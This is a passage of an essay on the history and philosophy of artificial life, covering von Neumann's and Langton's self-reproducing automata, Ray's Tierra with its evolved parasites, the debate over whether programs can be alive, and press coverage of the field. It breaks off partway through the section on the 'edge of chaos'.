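# Artificial life as a research field: its rise, its place at the margin, and what that suggests for AI safety

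## What artificial life is and how the field began in 1987

Artificial life is the study of life by building computer programs, robots or mixtures of chemicals that behave as living things do. Christopher Langton, an American computer scientist, coined the name, and in September 1987 he gathered about 160 people at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico for the first workshop on the subject. *What Is Artificial Life Today, and Where Should It Go?* (Dorin and Stepney, 2024) dates the field from that meeting, though the work it drew together went back to the 1950s. Researchers in the field want to understand life in general, and some also want to borrow its methods for engineering.

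Researchers classify artificial life by what they build with. Soft artificial life uses software. Craig Reynolds, a computer graphics programmer, gave each of several hundred animated birds a few rules about its nearest neighbours, and the birds flew as a flock. Hard artificial life uses robots and other hardware, such as a small programmable car that steers itself. Wet artificial life uses chemicals. The biochemist Gerald Joyce, for example, tried to get strands of genetic material to form on a template without the enzymes that do this job in cells. Reynolds, Joyce and the builders of the car all spoke at Los Alamos, according to *Notes on the Artificial Life Conference at Los Alamos, NM* by Apple Computer's Larry Yaeger (1987).

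Researchers have also disagreed since the field began about whether artificial systems can be alive. Strong artificial life is the position that some of these systems, including computer programs, are or could be alive. Weak artificial life is the position that they are only useful models of life.

### Machines that copy themselves

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann asked what kind of logical organisation would let a machine reproduce itself, leaving the chemistry aside. In *Artificial Life*, a later and shorter version of his founding paper, Langton retells the thought experiment von Neumann began with. A machine floats on a pond among loose machine parts. Given a description of any machine, it finds the parts and builds that machine. Given a description of itself, it builds another machine like itself, but this offspring has no description to work from and so cannot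 reproduce. Von Neumann therefore added a device that copies the description and attaches the copy to the offspring.

The description now has two uses. The machine carries it out as instructions, and the copier duplicates it as a string of marks without interpreting it. Cells use DNA in the same two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it whole for their daughter cells. Von Neumann worked out this scheme by reasoning about machines, independently of the biologists who worked out how cells do it.

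At the suggestion of his colleague Stanislaw Ulam, von Neumann got rid of the pond and the parts by moving the problem into a cellular automaton. This is a grid of cells that all change state at the same instant. Each cell follows the same fixed rule, which depends only on its own state and its neighbours' states. Von Neumann's version had 29 possible states per cell. He died before finishing it, and Arthur Burks, who had worked with him on early computers, completed the design and published it in 1966. In his handbook chapter *Artificial Life*, the philosopher Mark Bedau calls it the first artificial life model. It was a model on paper, and as late as 1984 Langton knew of nobody who had run it on a computer.

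John Conway's Game of Life, from the 1960s, is a much smaller cellular automaton, with two states, "alive" and "dead", and eight neighbours for every cell. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three neighbours are alive, and a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three are. Nothing in this rule suggests the patterns that appear when someone runs it. Some blink, "gliders" crawl across the grid, and "guns" fire gliders one after another. By arranging the starting cells carefully, people have even built a universal Turing machine in it, which can carry out any computation. Bedau notes that nobody would have found any of this without running the rule for thousands of steps on a large grid. That experience influenced much of what Langton later said about method.

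### Langton's loop, step by step

Von Neumann had looked for an organisation *sufficient* for self-reproduction. Langton (1984), in *Self-Reproduction in Cellular Automata*, asked how little is *necessary*. Some ways of getting copies in a grid are trivial. Under one simple addition rule, a single "on" cell soon gives rise to five separate "on" cells, but the rule directs the copying, not the cell. Earlier researchers had excluded such cases by requiring that a self-reproducing pattern also be able to build any other machine from its description. Langton objected that this requirement also excludes every living organism, since nobody has shown that any organism can do this. His looser test requires the pattern itself to direct the copying and to use its stored information in von Neumann's two ways, as instructions and as something to copy.

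He then built a pattern that passes, on a grid where each cell is in one of eight states, numbered 0 to 7. He adapted the grid from a design that E. F. Codd had published in 1968. A line of cells in state 1, with cells in state 2 along both sides, acts as an insulated wire. A signal is a pair of cells, a 7 or a 4 with a 0 behind it, that moves along the wire by one cell per time step. If the wire forms a closed loop, signals circulate in it for ever, so the loop acts as a memory.

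The difficulty is room. Codd's rules took six cells of instructions to lengthen a wire by one cell, so no loop could hold the plan for a loop of its own size. Langton saved space in two ways. He made the loop a square, so that it had to store only the instructions for one side and one corner and could run them four times. He also rewrote the rules so that a single 7 signal lengthens the wire by one cell and two 4 signals in a row turn it left. Eight signals are then enough, six 7s followed by two 4s, and the copying runs like this:

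1. The eight signals circulate in the square loop, which has a short arm at one corner. Where the arm branches off, each passing signal splits. One copy goes round the loop again, and the other runs out along the arm.
2. At the tip of the arm, the 7s extend the wire and the 4s bend it. By step 35 the first side and corner are there.
3. Two more circuits add two more sides and corners, by steps 70 and 105. At about step 124 the arm runs into its own base, fuses with it and closes a second square.
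4. Signals collide at the new junction and produce two others. A 5 runs back towards the parent, and the connecting arm withdraws behind it. A 6 runs into the new loop and starts an arm there. By step 128 the loops have separated.
5. At step 151 the offspring is identical to the parent as it was at step 0. The parent has meanwhile begun a fresh arm at its next corner.

A loop fits into a rectangle of 10 by 15 cells, whereas von Neumann's and Codd's machines take up many tens of thousands of cells. The loop carries out its instructions at the tip of its arm and copies them at the branching point, so one can see on the screen where it meets each part of Langton's test.

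If another loop already occupies the place for a loop's offspring, the arm retracts, a cell blocks the wire, and the circulating signals disappear one by one. Langton called the emptied loop "dead". A colony therefore grows somewhat like a coral reef, with loops reproducing at the edge around a core of dead ones. Because of crowding, the first loop reproduces four times and each of its immediate offspring only twice, although all of them are identical.

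Langton's loop passes a test that Langton wrote himself, and it does nothing except copy itself. Since the rule is deterministic and the copies are exact, no loop ever differs from its parent, which leaves no variation for natural selection to act on. Langton did show that reproduction does not require the ability to build everything. Von Neumann's work had suggested that any physical system able to carry out every computation could also support things that copy themselves. Hongler and Hudcová (2025) constructed a cellular automaton that can carry out every computation but supports self-copying only in trivial cases.

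### The workshop at Los Alamos

By the mid-1980s many people were doing this kind of work without knowing of each other. In his preface to the workshop proceedings, excerpted in *An Artificial Life Anthology* (jsr 2026), Langton wrote that he had spent years searching libraries and bookshops for a field he sensed but could not find, and that he had come upon the interesting papers almost by accident. He organized the workshop to solve this problem, with sponsorship from the laboratory's Center for Nonlinear Studies, the Santa Fe Institute (a private institute for research on complex systems) and Apple Computer.

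Langton announced the meeting on Usenet, an online discussion network. His call, *Non-carbon based life* (Langton, 1987), gave the dates as 21 to 25 September and listed the biologist Richard Dawkins and the computer scientist John Holland among the confirmed guests. Langton promised contributions to a "general theory of life" that would not depend on any particular material. He also offered $100 for the most lifelike software, hardware or "wetware" at an "artificial 4H-Show", a joking reference to the livestock shows of American farm clubs. Przemyslaw Prusinkiewicz of the University of Regina won with a program that grew flowers on the screen.

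Yaeger's notes give a fair idea of how varied the talks were. Randall Beer, who attended but did not present, remembered the meeting decades later as "more Burning Man than Royal Society". Stuart Kauffman argued from chemistry and graph theory that sets of molecules which help make one another should be common, so life was to be expected. Graham Cairns-Smith proposed that the first things on Earth to copy themselves were clay crystals. Steen Rasmussen estimated how likely an origin of life was and concluded, in Yaeger's summary, that a graduate student with an Olympic-sized swimming pool could produce one in a year or two. Other presentations covered a model ecology of foxes, rabbits and cabbages, a model of how a monkey's brain maps its fingers, and ethics. Eric Drexler spoke on molecular machines, and Hans Moravec expected human-level intelligence in computers within 20 to 50 years.

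Yaeger enjoyed nearly all of it. His one repeated complaint was that, in every program that simulated evolution, the programmer had fixed in advance which genes existed and what each one did. Evolution could shuffle these options but not add to them. Dawkins said the same about his own program, in which stick figures evolve into insect-like shapes. Several people called for an "open-ended" system without this limit, but nobody could suggest how to build one.

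*Artificial Life* (1987), a report in The New York Times, predicted that many colleagues would accuse the group of exaggeration, because they remembered how artificial intelligence researchers had oversold their field in the 1970s. One of the speakers, the biochemist Hyman Hartman, had his own cellular automaton on the screen behind him when he told the audience that they could build beautiful machines and end up "very, very far away from what you're trying to understand".

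### Langton's programme

*A New Definition of Artificial Life* reprints the core of Langton's introduction to the proceedings. Langton says people had come to call that introduction a manifesto. It rests on three ideas.

One of Langton's ideas was that biology should cover life "as it could be". All known organisms share a chemistry and, as far as anyone can tell, an ancestor. When biologists find a feature in all of them, they cannot tell whether life requires it or whether it is a historical accident that every organism inherited. To find out, they would need examples of life with a separate origin. They are unlikely to find any in space soon, so Langton proposed making some.

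If a program is not alive, it is not another example of life, and biologists still have only one. The case for a general theory therefore depends on the strong position, or something close to it. Langton's best answer to this problem, given in a 1995 interview that jsr's anthology also excerpts, was that the things that evolve in a computer are made of different stuff, but the process of evolution is the same. If that is right, artificial life supplies more examples of evolution, which would be valuable even to people who deny that it supplies more examples of life.

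Another idea is to study life by building instead of dissecting. Biologists start from the whole organism and work down to the molecules. Langton wanted to start with many simple parts that interact locally, with no central controller, and see what behaviour results. He compared this with synthetic chemistry, where making compounds not found in nature taught chemists a great deal about natural ones. His more technical reason was that it is very hard to work back from a complicated behaviour to the rules that produce it, but easy to write down rules and run them. For some machines, running them is the only way to find out what they do. Reynolds's flock is a good example of the approach, since none of its rules mentions a flock. Hartman's warning still applies, because the program shows that a few local rules *can* produce flocking, but finding out whether starlings follow those rules requires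 observing starlings.

The last idea is that life is a property of how matter is organised, not of the matter itself. Langton's 1989 paper, as quoted in the Binghamton University lecture notes *The logical mechanisms of life*, explicitly assumes that an organism's "logical form" can be separated from its material and that "aliveness" will turn out to belong to the form. On this view, a computer can support life just as a pond can. Langton thought that making life in a test tube, though perhaps worth a Nobel prize, would reveal little more about the range of possible life.

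Von Neumann had been less sure about leaving the chemistry out. He said that treating reproduction this abstractly throws "half of the problem out the window", possibly the more important half. Langton quoted the remark and answered that it depends on the question. Leaving out the chemistry loses the interesting part for someone asking how life arose on the early Earth, but not for someone asking how lifelike behaviour arises from simple parts of any kind. The answer is reasonable, but it concedes more than Langton acknowledged, because most biologists ask the first kind of question. In the same proceedings, according to the contents list of Langton (1989), *Artificial Life*, the theorist Howard Pattee cautioned that the field would have to distinguish simulating a thing from realising it.

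Langton made promises based on these ideas, some far more ambitious than others. The modest one was that artificial life would complement ordinary biology and give theoretical biologists better models. Biologists can judge this promise by whether they use the models.

He also promised a theory of life in general, able to make "universal statements about life wherever it may be found". To keep this promise, someone would have to find a regularity that holds in both organisms and built systems and that biologists had not already learned from organisms alone.

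The field's boldest promise, which Langton called the Strong Claim, was that people would eventually go beyond simulations and make life itself. "Artificial life will be genuine life," he told a reporter for Time's *In Search of Artificial Life*. "It will simply be made of different stuff." In *A New Definition*, he conceded that a machine that grows, reproduces and responds is not necessarily alive, just as a black thing is not necessarily a raven. He wrote that, for the time being, the field could study such machines without deciding whether they were alive.

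Researchers at Los Alamos had no agreed way to check the Strong Claim. Joyce suggested putting the artificial organism in a room with a biologist. It would be encouraging if the biologist came out and said the organism was alive, and better still if the organism came out and said so itself. In 1991 Doyne Farmer, the physicist who had summed up the workshop on its last day, and Alletta Belin wrote that they expected organisms of human design, "alive" under any reasonable definition, within fifty to a hundred years, a deadline of 2041 at the earliest. In 1987 the computer columnist A. K. Dewdney and others had given The New York Times a more immediate condition. They said models would have to combine growth, competition and evolution, and that so far they had seen only pieces of that.

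## The claim that a computer program can be alive

Langton's Strong Claim goes back to 1986, the year before the workshop, when he wrote that the field's ultimate goal was to build models "so life-like that they cease to be models of life" and become examples of it. He wanted them in a virtual medium, meaning inside a computer. Rennard (2004), in *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life*, traces the long debate that followed to that passage. Langton never set his reasoning out as a formal argument, but it comes to something like this:

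1. Whether a thing is alive depends on the organisation of its parts, not on their material.
2. The same organisation can occur in any suitable material.
3. The memory and processor of a computer are suitable, so a running program can have the organisation that living things have.
4. Therefore a running program can be alive.

Most of the dispute is about whether a computer counts as suitable. Few of the critics insist that only carbon will do.

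Steen Rasmussen gave a shorter argument at the second artificial life workshop, in 1990. He argued that a universal computer can simulate any physical process, that life is a physical process, and that there are criteria for telling living things from the rest, so life in a computer is possible. But simulating rain on a computer doesn't produce rain, so Rasmussen needs a reason to think that life differs from weather. Langton was more careful in the essay *Artificial Life*, where he warned against concluding that life "is" a computation. He wrote that computers themselves would not be alive, but would hold populations of informational "molecules", and any life would be found among those.

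### Thomas Ray's Tierra

In 1987 Dewdney and others had asked for one model that combined growth, competition and evolution. Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, soon had something close to it, a program he called Tierra, Spanish for Earth (Ray 1991, *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*). He had in mind the Cambrian explosion, which he dates to 600 million years ago, when many kinds of animal appeared in a short time, rather than the origin of life. So he wrote the first organism himself and left the rest to evolution.

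Ordinary computer code is a poor medium for evolution, because almost any random change breaks the program. Ray therefore invented a simulated computer with its own machine language. He kept the language to 32 instructions, similar in size to the genetic code, which has 64 triplets for 20 amino acids. He also removed numerical addresses, which jump instructions in most machine languages use to give the exact location to jump to. A Tierran jump instead carries a short pattern made of two do-nothing instructions, written as 0 and 1. If the pattern is 0001, the machine searches outward in both directions for the nearest 1110 and carries on from there. Ray took this idea from proteins, which drift about until complementary shapes fit together. The simulation was also safe, because the programs in it were only data. Ray worried that programs evolving in real machine code might become viruses that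 nobody could eradicate.

The organisms occupy a block of memory with room for 60,000 instructions, which Ray calls the soup. Each has its own simulated processor, and the system gives the processors short turns in rotation. Only the organism that owns a stretch of memory can write to it, but any organism can read and execute the code of any other. Most of the interesting behaviour in Tierra came from this difference in access.

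The system is designed to make errors. It flips about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that an organism copies. It also flips bits anywhere in the soup at a lower rate, so even an organism that nothing else killed would eventually die from mutations. Sometimes it carries out an instruction slightly wrong, for example by adding two instead of one.

Once the soup is about 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper starts killing organisms. Without it, Ray told the University of Delaware's *Messenger*, "there wouldn't be any room for anyone else to be born". Newborn organisms join the bottom of the reaper's queue and it kills whichever is at the top, so the risk of death rises with age. An organism also moves up the queue when it makes errors and down when it succeeds at certain difficult instructions.

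The first organism, which Ray calls the ancestor, is 80 instructions long, and 48 of those are do-nothing instructions that form its patterns. He wrote it to debug the simulator and gave it no ability except copying itself. It finds the patterns that mark its beginning (1111) and its end (1110), subtracts one address from the other to get its size, and obtains a second block of memory of that size. Then it calls its copying routine, which begins at another pattern (1100) and copies the code into the new block one instruction at a time. A "divide" instruction gives the daughter a processor, and the mother starts on the next daughter. The first replication takes 839 steps and each later one 813. After some 400,000 steps, which would have taken two minutes on Ray's laptop, about 375 organisms have filled the soup.

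### Parasites and counter-measures

Parasites typically emerged within the first few million steps. A single mutation can create one. If the third symbol of the pattern 1100 flips, the pattern at the head of the copying routine becomes 1110, which marks the end of the organism. The mutant then measures itself from its beginning to the false end, gets a length of 45 instructions instead of 80, and copies only those 45. The daughter has no copying routine and cannot reproduce alone. But when it calls the routine and the search finds no match in its own code, the search continues into the surrounding memory, usually to a distance of 200 to 400 instructions. If there is an 80-instruction organism within that range, the parasite uses its neighbour's routine to copy itself. This does not harm the host directly, but the host now has a shorter and better competitor.

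When Ray put this parasite together with the ancestor, the two settled into a stable cycle. Some organisms with 79 instructions were resistant to it. The parasite reproduced a little when placed between two of them, then died out. In freely evolving runs, the 79-instruction organisms sometimes dominated the soup for long periods while parasites kept appearing and failing to invade. Ray then found a 51-instruction descendant of the 45-instruction parasite that could live on the resistant organisms. It included a stretch of instructions whose origin he did not know. He tested fourteen related genotypes of the same length, and none could live on the resistant organisms.

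Another counter-measure was to take over the parasite's processor. Ray calls the organisms that did this hyper-parasites, and the one he describes differs from the ancestor by 19 instructions. A parasite calls a neighbour's copying routine and depends on that routine to return control at the end. The hyper-parasite's routine instead jumps into the hyper-parasite's own code, which loads the parasite's processor with the hyper-parasite's location and size. From then on, that processor produces hyper-parasites.

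Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct and left a soup of closely related organisms. Organisms then evolved that could reproduce only in groups, which cheats soon invaded. These organisms needed a similar organism next to them in memory for one of their jumps to reach the right place.

### Why Ray called it life and not a model

Ray's stated intent was "to synthesize rather than simulate life". His reason concerns where copying and selection happen. In the programs Yaeger complained about in 1987, an organism is a list of genes in a table, and the simulator copies the list if it scores well on a measure the programmer chose. A Tierran organism contains the instructions that copy it. Tierra's reaper does apply one built-in standard, moving organisms up or down its queue according to the errors they make, but no rule rewards resistance to 45s, which became an advantage only because of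 what else was in the soup. Ray would count any system as living if it replicates itself and is capable of open-ended evolution, meaning evolution that keeps producing new kinds of things. On that definition, he did not need to show that his organisms resembled animals.

Ray did choose a good deal, including the reaper and the rule that lets organisms execute each other's code, and he wrote the ancestor by hand. Langton's argument in *A New Definition of Artificial Life* implies that a handwritten ancestor does not by itself make its descendants artefacts. He distinguishes assembling a thing from outside, as people make clocks and termites make mounds, from the way a living thing divides and makes more of itself. A clock gets its purpose from the clockmaker, but if someone assembles a machine that reproduces and evolves, its descendants acquire ends of their own from natural selection. Langton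 saw no reason to give them a lower status because of how the line began. This seems right as far as it goes. If a chemist assembled a bacterium from bottled chemicals and it grew and divided, few people would deny that its great-granddaughters were alive.

*Digital Evolution as a Complex System* (Ray, 1994) describes the project as putting natural selection into a logical medium instead of a chemical one, which gives "new instances of evolution". This is a weaker claim than that the programs are new instances of life, and much easier to defend. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lenski later held that digital organisms are both an instance of evolution and a model of it.

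### Pattee: simulation and realisation

Howard Pattee's warning about simulation and realisation targets the premise that a running program can have the organisation of a living thing. Hubert's *simulation* quotes Pattee's definition of simulating a system as mapping its observable features onto symbols. A realisation is a functional replacement, judged by how well it works. An artificial heart valve, for example, has to let blood through in one direction, whereas a program that models the valve has to give the right numbers.

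Tierra fits Pattee's distinction awkwardly. Its copying, inheritance and natural selection count as realisations under that distinction. Ray did not map the features of any real organism onto the ancestor's 80 instructions, and when the ancestor copies itself, memory holds two strings where there was one, whatever anyone calls them. But Ray also introduces processor time as the "analog" of energy and memory as the "analog" of space, exactly the kind of mapping Pattee had in mind.

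Pattee also objected, in his later paper *The Physics of Symbols*, that Tierra, like Langton's loop, disregards elementary physical laws altogether. The objection comes from what he called the symbol–matter problem, which Thompson (2012) explains as a set of questions about how a material structure can work as a symbol, and whether life requires a symbolic genotype joined to a material body. In a cell, DNA is the description and proteins do most of the chemical work, whereas in Tierra one string of instructions fills both roles. But Ray pointed out that the same holds for the RNA world, an early stage of life in which, on a widely held hypothesis, the molecules that carried the genes also did the chemistry. If those molecules count as living, the lack of a separate body does not rule out that Tierra is alive. Pattee's objection therefore succeeds against part of what Ray claimed. It leaves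 open whether some other program could be a better candidate for life, and the philosopher Eric Olson counts Pattee among those who gave the strong position guarded support.

### Sober: which properties survive a change of material

At the second workshop, the philosopher Elliott Sober drew a comparison with functionalism in the philosophy of mind. Functionalists hold that a state is a pain or a belief because of what it does, so in principle something without neurons could have it. In *Learning from functionalism* (2010), the reprint of his paper, Sober points out that an engineer can use a computer to calculate how a bridge will behave under stress, "but the computer is not itself a bridge". He did not object to biologists using computers in this way. The question for the strong position is which biological properties a computer could have and which, like being a bridge, it could only simulate.

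Some properties clearly survive in a program. A program that adds is really adding, and one that plays chess is really playing chess, because only the pattern of moves matters. Digestion does not survive, because it requires breaking down food, and a program that models a stomach breaks nothing down. So the premise that the same organisation can occur in any suitable material is safe but has little content until someone specifies what "suitable" requires for each property. Tierra has properties of the same kind as adding and playing chess, such as replication and selection. A defender can answer that these are the ones that matter for life, but would need a theory of life to support that answer. Sober's objection shows that the strong argument is incomplete but does not refute it.

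### Harnad: the virtual fire

People often illustrate the objection by saying that a storm simulated on a computer gets nobody wet. Morris notes in *Rain and the brain* that they usually use this example when discussing consciousness, and sometimes attribute it to the philosopher John Searle. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made the same point about life, using fires and planets as examples.

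Harnad (1993), in *Artificial Life: Synthetic vs. Virtual*, divided the field's products into two groups. Synthetic life would consist of real things in the world, perhaps made of strange materials, and Harnad saw no reason why it should not be truly alive. Virtual life is purely computational. A computation manipulates symbols by rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes, and the symbols mean "planet" or "organism" only because people interpret them that way, as with the words in a book. A simulated solar system may predict the position of every planet, but nothing in it has mass or moves. Harnad held that, apart from the separate puzzle of the mind, a complete physical description of a living thing leaves no further fact to explain, so living is a physical process like burning or orbiting. He concluded that virtual life is not alive.

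In a pub in Flanders, Langton tried to persuade Harnad that a computer program could be alive. He asked what would be missing if someone encoded the whole early biosphere in a computer and let it run until it had evolved mammals, then people, then the two of them having this conversation. Harnad granted that every property of the real biosphere would have a counterpart in the program, but answered that a counterpart is still only a description. He thus accepts that material is irrelevant up to a point, but denies that a computer can be one of the suitable materials.

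Harnad (1994), in *Levels of Functional Equivalence in Reverse Bioengineering*, remarks that a virtual forest fire cannot spread to the real world. This objection is convincing against Langton's virtual biosphere but weaker against Tierra, because a Tierran organism does spread in the memory of a real machine and displaces others. Someone who knew nothing of Ray's vocabulary could inspect the memory and find the same string repeated hundreds of times, with variants.

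Harnad's rough test for life is whether synthetic creatures could eat natural species, be eaten by them, and survive and reproduce among them. Tierra cannot pass, partly because Ray deliberately sealed it off. Computer viruses do get out into the world and multiply, but Ray denied that they were alive because they do not evolve.

Rennard offers a different reply to Harnad's kind of objection, arguing that designers control a simulation, whereas in an artificial world the organisms' properties emerge from local rules and surprise the programmer. This reply fails because weather models also work from local rules and surprise the people who write them, yet they produce no real rain. Rasmussen answered that an organism's reality inside the computer has the same standing as ours. Rennard reports John Sullins's objection that this is circular, since the artificial reality must already be equal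 to ours before anything in it can be truly alive.

### What exactly would be alive?

Olson (1997), in *The Ontological Basis of Strong Artificial Life*, asked what someone is referring to when they point at a screen and say "that is alive". The field's enthusiasts had mostly skipped this question.

The organism might be a pattern of information, as Langton's talk of informational molecules suggests. But information in this sense does not change, whereas living things grow and die. When someone corrupts a copy of a program, the program itself, the thing under copyright, stays as it was. An elephant also embodies a pattern of information, so if the pattern were alive, there would be two living elephants wherever there seemed to be one. Olson raises the same difficulty for the idea that the organism is an electronic process. An elephant's metabolism is something that happens to the elephant,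 and it lacks the elephant's physical features.

Olson concludes that the most defensible candidate is a spidery physical object of metal and silicon inside the machine, held together by an electronic process much as chemistry holds together the atoms of a bacterium. It would die when the program stopped, "leaving behind a wiry corpse". Olson calls this proposal bold but "not obviously absurd". It would also avoid Harnad's objection, because a piece of hardware is not a description of anything.

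The idea seems strained when applied to Tierra, though. A daughter organism would consist of memory cells that were already there and had done the same sort of thing for whatever occupied them before. Nothing grows except the number of cells in a given state. Olson's question does not contradict any of the premises, but anyone who accepts the conclusion needs to answer it.

### Definitions and metabolism

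All these replies depend on what life is, and there is no generally accepted definition. Ray avoided the problem by stating his own, which requires open-ended evolution. Rennard cites measurements by the philosopher Mark Bedau and colleagues, who tracked how adaptive success builds up over time in the fossil record and in artificial systems. In a close relative of Tierra it rose and then stayed flat, unlike in the biosphere, and a later study found much the same in Tierra. If so, Tierra's evolution is not open-ended, and its organisms are not alive by Ray's definition. Ray's remedy was to give Tierra a bigger world by spreading a version of it over the Internet.

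Others use a checklist to judge whether something is alive. Farmer and Belin listed eight criteria, including self-reproduction, stability under perturbation and the ability to evolve. The Danish theorist Claus Emmeche applied the list to Tierra and, by Rennard's account, had reservations about only three. Tierran organisms use up no matter when they reproduce, their stability is weak, and it is doubtful whether shuffling electrical states counts as metabolism.

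Metabolism is the most serious of these. If it only means using energy, Tierra's organisms have it, but so does a spreadsheet program. In a stricter sense, an organism metabolises if it takes in energy and material, stores them, and uses them to build and repair its own body. Tierra's organisms don't do this. The system gives each one processor time, which it cannot save or run out of.

Someone could write a simulated world in which programs had to find and hoard processor time. A critic who still denied that this was metabolism would have to say that only physical energy counts, which would reject the premise that life depends on organisation, not material. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, the biologists who defined life as autopoiesis (a network of processes that keeps producing its own components and boundary), came close to this position by requiring the network to exist in physical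 space. Rennard replies that some plainly lifeless things also meet their definition, such as convection cells in a heated liquid.

The objection from metabolism defeats the claim that Tierra's programs are alive. It rules out life in every possible program only if metabolism is essential to life and must be physical. Biologists have only one group of related organisms from which to judge whether that is so.

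### Rennard's deadlocks

This last problem belongs to what Rennard calls the "twin deadlocks" of strong artificial life. The first is the difficulty of defining life. Life probably arose by degrees, so any sharp definition will draw its line in an arbitrary place. That seems bearable, since some things can still be clearly alive and others clearly not. The other deadlock is worse because it is circular. Langton wanted a second example of life in order to learn what life in general is, but nobody can tell whether they have made one without already knowing that. This circularity undermines both confident use of the premise that life is a matter of organisation and confident denials of it.

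The other deadlock is computationalism, the view that any physical process is a kind of computation, which a computer can therefore re-create. Rennard thinks it can be neither proved nor refuted and calls it "a matter of faith". Rasmussen's argument depends on computationalism because it starts from it. Ray's argument depends on it less, since he was not re-creating a physical process, and it would survive if computers could not re-create some processes.

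Rennard expected experiments to settle the dispute, because the concept of life would shift as programs acquired more of the properties that people associate with it. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought the dispute distracted from questions of method. *Life, "Artificial Life," and Scientific Explanation*, a philosophical paper written in response to Sober, asks what the concept of life contributes to biology beyond the signs of life, which is a good question for both sides.

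In *Computational Realizations of Living Systems*, Chu and Ho (2007) found no convincing example of a living system in software, but also no hard argument that one was impossible. They thought researchers lacked an understanding of what makes a system come alive more than they lacked computing power.

The most recent full assessment is by the computer scientist Susan Stepney. Her *Towards Origins of Virtual Artificial Life* (2025) compares several definitions of life and builds from them one that an engineer could use, with abstract requirements, general designs that might meet them, and specific mechanisms. *Substrate-Coupled Artificial Life* (2026), a preprint that builds on her work, lists the requirements as autopoiesis, agency and open-ended adaptation. Stepney finds that no virtual system yet meets them all, but she sees significant progress on individual mechanisms and "arguably, partially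 alive systems", which implies that life comes in degrees.

The obstacles the preprint takes from her overview are old. Virtual worlds leave out thermodynamics, which is the metabolism objection again, and symbolic code is brittle. In 1991 Ray quoted Farmer and Belin, who called overcoming this brittleness "probably the central problem" of the field, and he had designed Tierra's language to get round it.

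## Press attention in the early 1990s and what it cost the field

The Strong Claim appealed to the press. The New York Times ran its 1987 report on the Los Alamos workshop under the headline "Can Computers Discern the Soul?", although few reporters had attended. Kevin Kelly of Whole Earth Review recalled in *Out of Control* (Kelly, 1994) that he was "one of the few journalists attending". More journalists came to the second workshop, in Santa Fe in February 1990. *Artificial Life II Conference Report* (Yaeger, 1990) puts attendance at about 160 scientists and few journalists in 1987, and about 340 scientists and "quite a number of journalists" in 1990. These figures are rough, since Kelly's report of the second meeting mentions only 200 researchers.

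The day after that meeting closed, Science News ran a feature titled "Stepping Closer to Reality". Two weeks later The New York Times published *Beyond Artificial Intelligence, the Search for Artificial Life* (1990), which began with computer viruses spread by vandals and then turned to scientists who hoped to put self-copying programs to good use. Coverage of Ray's Tierra followed. In April 1991 Ray won second place and $15,000 in an IBM supercomputing competition, and the University of Delaware's *Messenger* listed the publications that had since covered his work, including Nature, New Scientist and The Chronicle of Higher Education.

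Technology journalist Steven Levy's book *Artificial Life* followed in June 1992. Mitchell Waldrop's *Complexity*, about the Santa Fe Institute, appeared the same year, and Kelly's *Out of Control* two years later. Also in 1992, Maxis, the company behind SimCity, released SimLife, a game in which players altered the genes of plants and animals. Langton gave these writers vivid material. Kelly recounts that Langton broke 35 bones in a hang-gliding crash and felt his mind "reboot" as he recovered, and that, alone one night with the Game of Life running, Langton sensed something alive in the room.

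### What researchers said and what writers added

The claim that programs could be alive came from the researchers themselves, who made some of the boldest statements of it. *Selected Notes from the Second Artificial Life Conference* (Kelly, 1990) quotes Langton as saying of work in the field, "It is real life in an artificial medium." According to an extract that Whole Earth Review printed in 1992, Ray told Levy that "virtual life is out there, waiting for us to create environments" for it.

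Journalists tended to remove the conditions and the future tense from researchers' claims. Langton had told Time that artificial life *will* be genuine life, but the magazine wrote in its subtitle that some scientists believed things inside their computers were already alive, and that "What's really scary is that it may be true". In a sidebar on complexity, Time quoted Langton saying only "That was a watershed" about his loop, which does nothing but copy itself. The writer then asked whether something that looks, walks and quacks like a duck is a duck, and answered on behalf of "many complexity theorists" that it is and that "they've created a silicon-based life-form".

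Levy's publisher advertised his book as news of "the existence of new varieties of life", one of which might become "our best weapon in the war against AIDS". In August 1992 a reviewer for The Christian Science Monitor concluded in *Virtual 'Life' Evolves in the Lab* that "drawing distinctions between simulation and reality may no longer be a fruitful pursuit". Since 1987, Pattee had been urging the field to distinguish between the two.

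Levy also treated press coverage as a scientific result. In August 1991, the New York Times reported that scientists were again debating where to draw the line between life and non-life. Levy took this as a sign that Tierra had already begun to change perceptions in the way Ray wanted.

Institutions also promoted the field. In *Narratives of Artificial Life*, the literary scholar Katherine Hayles describes a videotape that the Santa Fe Institute made to publicise its work and calls it "an unabashed promotion". Ray narrates while the camera flies over a landscape inside a computer, where Tierra's organisms appear as stylised ants. Tierra's actual display was a bar chart of the number of programs of each length.

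### The edge of chaos

The best example of a claim that went beyond its evidence began with lambda, a number Langton defined for the rules of cellular automata. Such a rule is a table that lists a cell's next state for each possible neighbourhood. Langton picked one state as the resting state, and lambda is the share of table entries that lead to any other state.

In one simple system, each cell in a row is 0 or 1 and adopts the majority state among itself and its two neighbours. Four of the eight possible neighbourhoods (011, 101, 110 and 111) lead to 1, so with 0 as the resting state, lambda is 4/8, or 0.5. In the Game of Life, a cell and its eight neighbours can form 2⁹ = 512 patterns. A dead cell comes alive in 56 of them, the number of ways to choose three living neighbours out of eight. A living cell survives in 28 + 56 = 84, those with two or three living neighbours. Lambda is therefore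 140/512, or about 0.27.

Langton sampled two-dimensional automata at random for different values of lambda and looked at their typical behaviour. At low values the grid soon froze. As lambda rose, he got repeating patterns, then long-lived and complicated structures, and then apparent randomness. He compared this change to the transition between a solid and a fluid, and in 1990 he put the critical value at about 0.24, close to the value for the Game of Life, which can carry out any computation. He reasoned that computing requires both storing and sending information, and that a frozen grid sends nothing while a chaotic one soon loses what it stored.

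This was a reasonable guess about where to look for automata that compute. But according to Yaeger, Langton said in his Santa Fe talk that he believed living systems had been able to evolve only at this "edge of chaos", and he conjectured that organisms evolve so as to stay near it. Kelly shortened this for his readers to the "creed" that "life is lived on the edge of chaos".

The apparent evidence came from Norman Packard, a co-worker of Langton's who had coined the phrase. In 1988 he evolved automata for a task on a ring of cells, each 0 or 1. After some number of steps, every cell should be 1 if more than half started as 1, and 0 otherwise. This is hard because each cell's next state depends only on itself and three neighbours on each side, while the answer depends on the whole ring.

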